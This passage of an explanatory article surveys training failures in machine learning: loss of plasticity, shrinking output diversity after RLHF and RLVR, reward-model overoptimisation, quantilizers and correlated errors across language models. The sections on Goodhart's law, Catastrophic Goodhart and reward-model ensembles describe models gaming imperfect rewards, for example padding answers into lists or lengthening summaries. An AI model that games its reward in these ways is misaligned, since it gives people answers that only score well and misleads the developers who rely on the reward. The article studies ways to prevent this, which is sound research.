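In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 1 in 100,000, so the method reset about one of them every 200 updates, or about 5,400 over roughly a million updates. The network showed no loss of plasticity, even with all 100 classes. With a related adjustment, the walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps.

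That adjustment was L2 regularisation, an older method that pulls every weight towards zero at each update. On its own, it kept networks learning for at least 5,000 pairs of ImageNet classes. But the robot's network needed such a strong pull that the robot got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. With continual backpropagation, a pull one-tenth as strong was enough.

Continual backpropagation should add little computation, since it stores only a score and an age for each unit. Its main drawback is that the score reflects only recent inputs. If a unit stops contributing, its score halves in 69 updates and falls below 1% of its old value in about 460. A unit that mattered only for an earlier task soon gets a low score, and resetting it destroys what it had learned. Developers who prune networks use similar scores and run a similar risk, as Hooker and colleagues' results on noisy images showed.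 Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score, but they did not try to prevent forgetting. Results in the robot experiments also depended heavily on the replacement rate.

An alternative is to train a new network for every task. On the 5,000th pair of classes, a new network reached nearly the same accuracy as continual backpropagation, but it needed about 125 passes through the training images instead of ten, so the benefit of continual backpropagation there was mostly speed. A robot that stores little of its past experience would lose much more by starting with a new network, because it would have to relearn everything.

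How far these results apply to large language models is uncertain. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of such models impossible, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars. In the digit experiments, wider networks lost less of their ability to learn, although even networks with layers of 10,000 units lost some. The researchers expect little benefit from preventing the loss in a model that trains once on a large dataset and then on a few smaller ones, because the damage builds up over many tasks. A language model that a company kept updating for years would be closer to their experiments, but they say developers usually fix a model's weights before release and eventually train a replacement from scratch.

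### Less varied answers after training on human preferences

Language models do show a different kind of narrowing, in what they write. For each token it writes, a model calculates a probability for every option. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. As with effective rank, exp(H) is the effective number of options. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, and exp(1.39) is about 4. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0 and the effective number of options is 1.

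*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured how training on human preferences, which developers were already using for chat models, affected the variety of a model's answers. The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its scores from a reward model, which was trained to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. They had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

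After reinforcement learning, the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful change in variety on a second task, following instructions, perhaps because their measures were designed for shorter texts.

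GPT-4, acting as a judge, also rated the final version's summaries higher, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the model had not trained on. This training therefore helps someone who wants one good summary, but it may be worse for generating ten different story ideas.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a slower method, in which the earlier version wrote 16 summaries and the reward model picked the best. The chosen summaries were better than those from reinforcement learning, and across different posts they were at least as varied as the earlier version's on two of the three measures. So using a reward model doesn't by itself make the output uniform. But this method generates 16 summaries for every one it delivers, while reinforcement learning needs extra computation only once, during training. On the instruction task, reinforcement learning also gave better answers.

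Counting every difference between outputs can overstate how useful those differences are. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* also found less varied wording and sentence structure after preference training, but proposes counting variety only among outputs that are good enough to use. For example, a model might write 16 different stories, of which four are usable. After training, it might write 12 usable stories, made up of six different stories each told twice. The second set is more repetitive, but it gives an editor six different usable stories to choose from instead of four.

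### One attempt or hundreds

Mathematics and programming allow a clearer test, because a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model typically receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

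pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model (the version before this training) solves one in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model's average score is 11% with one attempt per problem and 99.7% with 256. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average score rises to 45% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 256.

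Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They used a common training method called GRPO to train it on 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems, then tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
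| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 training steps, the model's score on new problems rose 14.9 points with one attempt and fell 0.8 points with 256 attempts. Over the next 300 steps, the one-attempt score rose 3.2 points and the 256-attempt score fell 4.4. The one-attempt score on the training problems rose another 16.4 points over those 300 steps, so the model was mostly getting better at those particular problems. These figures fit the view in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that the loss of variety is a form of overtraining. Stopping at 150 steps would have preserved most of the one-attempt gain on new problems and avoided most of the 256-attempt loss.

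Yue and colleagues report that with enough attempts, base models overtook trained ones on all the benchmarks and in all the model families they tested. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In their comparison of six training methods, however, three produced models that scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than the base model with 256 attempts at the new problems. On an easier test, MATH500, all six produced models that scored higher than the base model. This training therefore doesn't always cause narrowing, at least when it is short.

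On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of a programming test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model missed.

A model given hundreds of attempts might guess some numerical answers correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. In one set of easier problems, they checked those that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In one attempt at an AIME problem, the base model twice reached an impossible result and started again before getting the correct answer.

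The narrowing matters when someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with reliable tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes. According to the table, she would do better with the base model than with the one trained for 450 steps, although making many attempts takes more computation. A user who can't check the answers has to rely on a single one, and the trained model is right nearly three times as often. A developer with a reliable checker could also keep both models and run the base model only on problems that the trained one fails.

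### Performance bought with entropy

Training usually lowers entropy, but that explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which makes less likely tokens appear more often, until its entropy matched the base model's. When allowed many attempts at each problem, the trained model scored slightly better than before but still below the base model. Training had also changed which solutions the model was likely to produce.

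*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why entropy falls. In methods such as GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the update favours attempts that score above the group's average. Entropy falls when the update reinforces a choice that was already common and rises when it reinforces a rare one, but rare choices seldom come up. For example, a method the model uses in 2% of attempts has only a 15% chance of appearing in a group of eight.

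Working with 11 open models from four families, Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and that 76% of the eventual improvement came in the same period. Across these runs, the test score R and the entropy H closely followed the formula

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the experiment. Under the formula, the score rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of options, falls towards one. The score reaches its maximum, b − a, when H = 0 and exp(H) is 1.

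With the invented values a = 100 and b = 150, a model that starts with an entropy of 0.3 has about 1.35 effective options per token and scores 15%. When its entropy has fallen by 73%, to 0.081, it has about 1.08 options and scores 41.6%. The ceiling is 50%, so the model has made 76% of its possible gain, which matches the average that Cui and colleagues observed. Under the formula, it can gain at most another 8.4 points, however long training continues.

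The training method may also explain why progress stops. When all eight attempts at a problem give the same answer, they all get the same reward. None scores above the average, so the update doesn't reinforce any of them.

Low entropy may also make a model's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models whose entropy fell furthest were the worst calibrated. Poor calibration makes it harder for users to tell which answers to check.

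### Whether better training can avoid the limit

The formula describes training without measures to preserve entropy, so the ceiling it predicts depends as much on the training method as on the model. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more training could make a model surpass its base version. Their longest controlled run was 450 steps on 2,000 problems, which is weak evidence about training on a far larger scale.

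One response is to change the order of the problems. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt in 1,000. A group of eight attempts then has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, and without one the model learns nothing from the problem. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 34%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can enable a model to solve problems its base version could not.

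A model can also get past the limit by learning from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable system, and it stayed well ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts. But this method requires a stronger model to exist already.

The KL penalty, the most familiar form of regularisation, lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of its earlier version. It did not help in either of the experiments that tested it. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a stronger penalty reduced both the quality and the variety of summaries. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left the score with one attempt about the same but greatly lowered the score with 128 attempts.

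Such a penalty probably offers little protection because it is so small compared with the reward. If a model drops 99% of its former answers and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the usual KL measure is ln 100, or about 4.6. With Yue and colleagues' weight of 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.005, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Its small size doesn't explain why the penalty made matters worse.

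More targeted methods have done better. PPO and GRPO limit how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that this upper limit reduces entropy, and a method called Clip-higher relaxes it. Cui and colleagues' methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, instead limit the updates that would reduce entropy most, which are updates to tokens that are already likely and lead to above-average rewards. The table shows Cui and colleagues' results for a 32-billion-parameter model, from *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their method with the training library verl.

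| Training method | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as with plain GRPO, even after entropy under GRPO had levelled off. Average scores across seven tests were 6.4 points higher than with plain GRPO for the larger model and 2.0 points higher for one with 7 billion parameters, so plain GRPO had stopped well short of what the larger model could reach. The biggest gains are imprecise, because 15 points on AIME24 is only four or five problems. The scores also don't show whether the model solved anything that its base version couldn't solve in hundreds of attempts, which was Yue and colleagues' question.

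*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and at points where models checked or corrected their own work. Giving extra credit to high-entropy choices during training raised scores when models had many attempts at a problem, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Keeping entropy high can reduce accuracy on some tasks. Clip-higher gained 13.8 points on AIME24 but lost 7.0 on MATH-500, where plain GRPO was already right most of the time and had less to gain from exploring. KL-Cov avoided that loss, so developers who see it may be able to prevent it by switching methods.

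More exploration can also take more computation. Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, which raises the chance of seeing a method the model uses 2% of the time from 15% to 48%. The trained model did slightly better when tested with many attempts, though still worse than its base version. But each training step took more computation, so the researchers could run only 220 steps, and the one-attempt score was lower because training had not finished. DAPO, a method that keeps sampling until a group contains both right and wrong answers, needed three to six times as many samples per batch as the other methods. It had the highest one-attempt score on the training problems, but on new problems it had the lowest score of the six methods when each was given 256 attempts.

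## Limiting the optimisation of an imperfect reward

A program can't check the quality of a summary or a piece of advice the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers therefore train the language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, as Kirk and colleagues did with summaries. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training that maximises the score favours both kinds of answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

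### How a mostly accurate score picks a bad answer

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

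The reward correctly ranks answer A above answer B, and these two make up 98% of the model's answers. But answer C, the worst, has the highest reward, so a model that maximises the reward always gives C.

Best-of-n sampling is a milder kind of optimisation, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four, mostly because A replaces B. It falls back to its starting level by 19 answers and is only 0.47 with 100, because C turns up in 87% of batches that large.

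### An experiment with a stand-in for people

To find this turning point in a real model, developers would have to ask people to judge many answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

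Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its KL divergence from the starting model. If P(x) is the optimised model's probability of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the starting model's, then

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

This is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as answers that used to be rare become common. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score R closely followed

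R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this is at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 147 answers per prompt. Six answers already give about three quarters of that gain, and by 22,000 answers the score has fallen back to about three quarters. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 0.74 when d is about 7.4, and the whole gain is lost when d reaches about 20.

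Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, half of any increase in the proxy's score reflects better quality, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and it will still do so when answers become far too long.

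Larger proxies had a lower β. If β falls from 0.25 to 0.2 in the best-of-n example, the peak gold score rises from 1 to 1.25, but reaching it takes about 1,400 answers instead of 147. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

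Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

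Developers can also pause training, collect comparisons of the model's current answers and train a new reward model on those comparisons. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same distance into k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the final score. In the reinforcement-learning example, two rounds would raise the score from 0.74 to 1.25. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

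The experiment leaves out human labelling errors, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, so optimising against their judgements could do harm that these curves don't show.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The usual safeguard against this decline is the KL penalty, which failed to preserve variety in the experiments by Kirk, Yue and their colleagues. With the penalty, training maximises

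average reward − λ × KL

A larger λ keeps the model closer to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, but also discourages better answers that the starting model rarely gave.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful if developers know where the true score peaks, but they need that score to find the peak.

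*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) links the useful distance to the amount of data. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the true score grew roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. So beyond a certain distance, a looser limit brings nothing without more data, and data helps slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

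A KL penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed (extreme values are rare, but not exponentially rare), a model can get an enormous average reward while staying almost identical to the starting model.

To see how, suppose the starting model has a 1/t² probability of giving an answer that the reward overrates by t points. Raising that probability to 1/t adds about one point to the average reward, because one answer in t then gets t extra points. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, and what it would require if the original probability were e^(−t), as in a light-tailed distribution.

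| Size of the error, t | KL needed, heavy-tailed | KL needed, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000013 | 1.00 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the larger the error the model exploits, the less KL it needs for each extra point of reward. The model can therefore raise its average reward without limit while the penalty stays close to zero, nearly all its answers stay the same and its average quality hardly changes. In the light-tailed case, each extra point requires about one unit of KL however large the error is, so the penalty can limit the exploitation. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough raises true quality to any desired level.

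They then looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave rewards that roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether its rewards for random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring inputs found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Using that input in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require more than 13 units of KL divergence, so it would be a very poor way to exploit the model.

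These tests are fairly reassuring, but they cover only two reward models. They also measured the reward rather than the errors themselves, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving them. The favourable theorem also assumes that the errors are independent of quality, which is unlikely. However, the failure theorem shows only that a model with this failure exists, and Kwa and colleagues think that training would more likely produce a different model. A developer can rule the failure out by capping the reward, but the reward then gives no incentive to improve an answer that has reached the cap.

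### Several reward models at once

A penalty on distance discourages good and bad changes alike. An ensemble of reward models might distinguish them if the models' scores differ on the answers that one of them overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies each method to four invented answers, with half the variance subtracted in the third method.

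| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Excellent, underrated by one model | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the bad answer in the second row above the good one, while the two cautious rules reject it. Taking the lowest score is so cautious that it also rejects the excellent answer. None of the rules helps with the last row.

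Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels, to roughly match how often human judges disagree. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined under either cautious rule, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, or 75% higher with noisy labels. These scores come from the end of a very long search, when the gold score with a single model has probably passed its peak, so stopping earlier would have recovered part of the difference.

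With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. This penalty hardly affected performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the score considerably. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit. Training them from an existing language model takes much less compute than building a larger one, although each of them must score every answer.

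Coste and colleagues' five reward models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random choices made during their final training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether more diversity would help. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds, then trained each five times on people's preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

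The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers that optimisation selects. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 options, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, so comparing them was less likely to reveal their errors.

In one test, single reward models and ensembles of five picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining therefore more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble, but it is by far the most expensive way to build one.

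Even these ensembles failed when all their members rewarded the same wrong thing. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the posts. On another task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, because a summary with few claims contains few errors.

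Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but often err in the same direction on answers far from their training data. Optimisation moves the language model towards those answers, causing a common-mode failure like the geometry mistake that many coding agents made. Coste and colleagues' more favourable results came from a gold model's labels, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used people's preferences, which are closer to what developers face. A judge not trained on the preference data measured a larger decline than the larger reward model did, so a judge trained on the same data can miss errors it shares with the reward model being optimised.

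Researchers have since tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three separate final layers, each producing a score, and reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of this kind resisted reward hacking less well than ensembles whose members each had their own small set of extra weights throughout the network. *UMM-RM* itself merges several specialised sub-networks into one reward model. The merged model takes little computation to run, but it gives only one score, so a developer can no longer use disagreement between scores as a warning.

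### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits optimisation without trying to detect errors. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the idea. The designer chooses a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

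Let p(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer takes each of them with probability p(a)/q and never takes the rest. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ (best fraction) p(a)h(a)/q ≤ (1/q) × Σ (all actions) p(a)h(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, so a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large.

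Suppose that ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million times, and q is 1%. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 times. Out of a million equally likely actions, it picks at random from the 10,000 with the highest scores, and in the worst case the disastrous action is among them. A maximiser would take that action every time if it had the highest score.

The next table shows what we give up for this protection if the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve and the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Scores are in standard deviations above the average.

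| Fraction, q | Average score | Highest chance of disaster | Score minus expected harm, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.57 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 100 | −6.04 |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less to the score than the step before. Of these five settings, 1% gives the best guaranteed result.

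Best-of-n sampling offers similar protection, since choosing the best of 100 random actions makes any given action at most 100 times as likely. But in this example, its average score would be 2.51, compared with 2.67 for a quantilizer with the same limit. As the blog post *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher average score under such a limit.

A KL penalty has no such limit. In the heavy-tailed example, it allowed a one-in-a-million error to become a thousand times as likely while barely increasing the penalty. A quantilizer with q at 1% could make the same error at most 100 times as likely.

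The best setting of q depends on how common overrated actions are among ordinary ones, which the designer usually doesn't know, so a safe bound on harm isn't enough to choose it. In the example with three answers, a quantilizer with q set to 50% gives A 96% of the time and C 4%, for an average quality of 0.88. At 10%, the average quality is 0.80, and at 2% the quantilizer always gives C.

The bound also depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If that behaviour causes a disaster one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q at 1% may cause one as often as one time in ten. *When to use quantilization* adds that the method suits cases where the score leaves out possible harms but no large benefits. If the score might also leave out enormous benefits, a quantilizer could make those benefits rarer, and only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the hidden harm can never exceed a modest amount, the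 designer might as well maximise the score.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. With a risk of one in 10,000 each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%, compared with 1% for ordinary behaviour. Decisions that build on each other weaken it even more. Suppose a disaster takes three particular actions in a row, each of which a person would take with a probability of 1%. Ordinary behaviour then leads to the disaster one time in a million, but if each action is the highest-scoring 1% at its step, the quantilizer takes all three every time. The designer can restore the limit of one in 10,000 by having the system choose once among whole plans, but it then optimises only once instead of at every step.

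Another worry is that the system might score well by building a maximiser to do the task. MIRI answers that people rarely do this, so a quantilizer rarely would either. The bound covers this case as long as the designer's distribution gives this action a low probability.

Competition may be harder to deal with. In the table, a rival that uses 0.01% instead of 1% raises its score from 2.67 to 3.96 and its maximum chance of disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Customers who see only the scores would prefer the rival. As in Schneier's argument about lifeboats, a limit that every firm had to obey would remove the disadvantage of optimising less. However, it is much harder for an inspector to check how hard a system optimises than to count lifeboats.

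## Language models that make the same mistakes

Competition can also lead firms to rely on the same model. If one model is the most accurate available, each firm has a good reason to choose it, but then they all make its mistakes. This is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where planting a single crop everywhere lets one disease ruin the whole harvest. The term also covers firms that use different models that make similar mistakes.

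The usual concern about a shared model is that it will do much worse after an unexpected shock, even if it does better in normal conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

### Two firms and one better algorithm

In their model, two competing firms screen job applicants. Each can use its own method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. In a simplified version with invented numbers, one applicant is outstanding, the rest are ordinary, and each firm hires one person. A firm's own method ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's method, while the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When a method doesn't rank her first, it ranks her too low for a firm using it to hire her. If both firms try to hire her, each succeeds half the time.

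| Screening methods | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Firm 1 gains 15 points by adopting the algorithm. That leaves Firm 2 at 32.5%, so Firm 2 gains 2.5 points by adopting it too. Neither firm then wants to switch back, but both do worse than before the algorithm existed. When the firms use separate methods, an applicant whom one firm overlooks gets a second chance at the other, and both overlook her only 25% of the time. A single mistake by a shared algorithm excludes her from both, which happens 30% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because too many drivers take it.

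This happens only when the algorithm is better than the firms' own methods, but not by too much. In the example, its success rate must be between about 67% and 75%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own method. Above it, the firms do better sharing the algorithm than they did without it, though they would hire her more often if only one of them used it.

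Later work suggests that the damage is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that self-interested choices can reduce overall welfare in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to it. In the example above, the firms' choices reduce the chance that either firm hires the outstanding applicant. It falls from 85% to 70%, a relative loss of about 18%. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve greatly when firms consider what their rivals will do instead of simply following the algorithm's recommendations. For example, a firm might approach a slightly lower-ranked applicant whom fewer rivals are pursuing.

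### How often different models share errors

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* that systems built from the same data or models tend to give the same people the same outcomes. Many language models share such components, so a firm may not avoid these problems by using a different language model from its rivals.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often models share errors. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

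| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| The same, if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, coming from the same company added about 2 points to the agreement rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On Hugging Face, the increases were about 7 points for sharing a company and 5 for higher accuracy. So a firm that replaces one leading model with another may gain little independence. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. One model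 from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

### How much agreement to expect

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and of the models that get it wrong, 80% choose one and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models that err independently will then agree 66% of the time, twice the rate expected if they picked wrong answers at random.

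Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the amount of excess agreement depends on how often the researcher expects independent models to agree. A common baseline considers only each model's accuracy. If two models are each right half the time, it predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of questions. But suppose each model gets 90% right on the easy half of the questions and 10% right on the hard half. Independent models will then agree on 82% of questions.

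When Jo and colleagues also estimated how difficult each answer choice was, the excess agreement on Helm shrank greatly, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same weakness, the questions it affects simply look hard.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to err alike. The random forests appeared independent when analysed on their own, and their shared errors became visible only when the researchers added other kinds of model that got different cases wrong. OpenAI's models on Helm showed the same pattern. The Helm result could therefore mean that there is little monoculture, or too much for the data to reveal.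 The evidence from Hugging Face is clearer, because the models there fell into two groups that matched who had developed them rather than which subjects they were good at. The researchers conclude that some monoculture exists in that collection.

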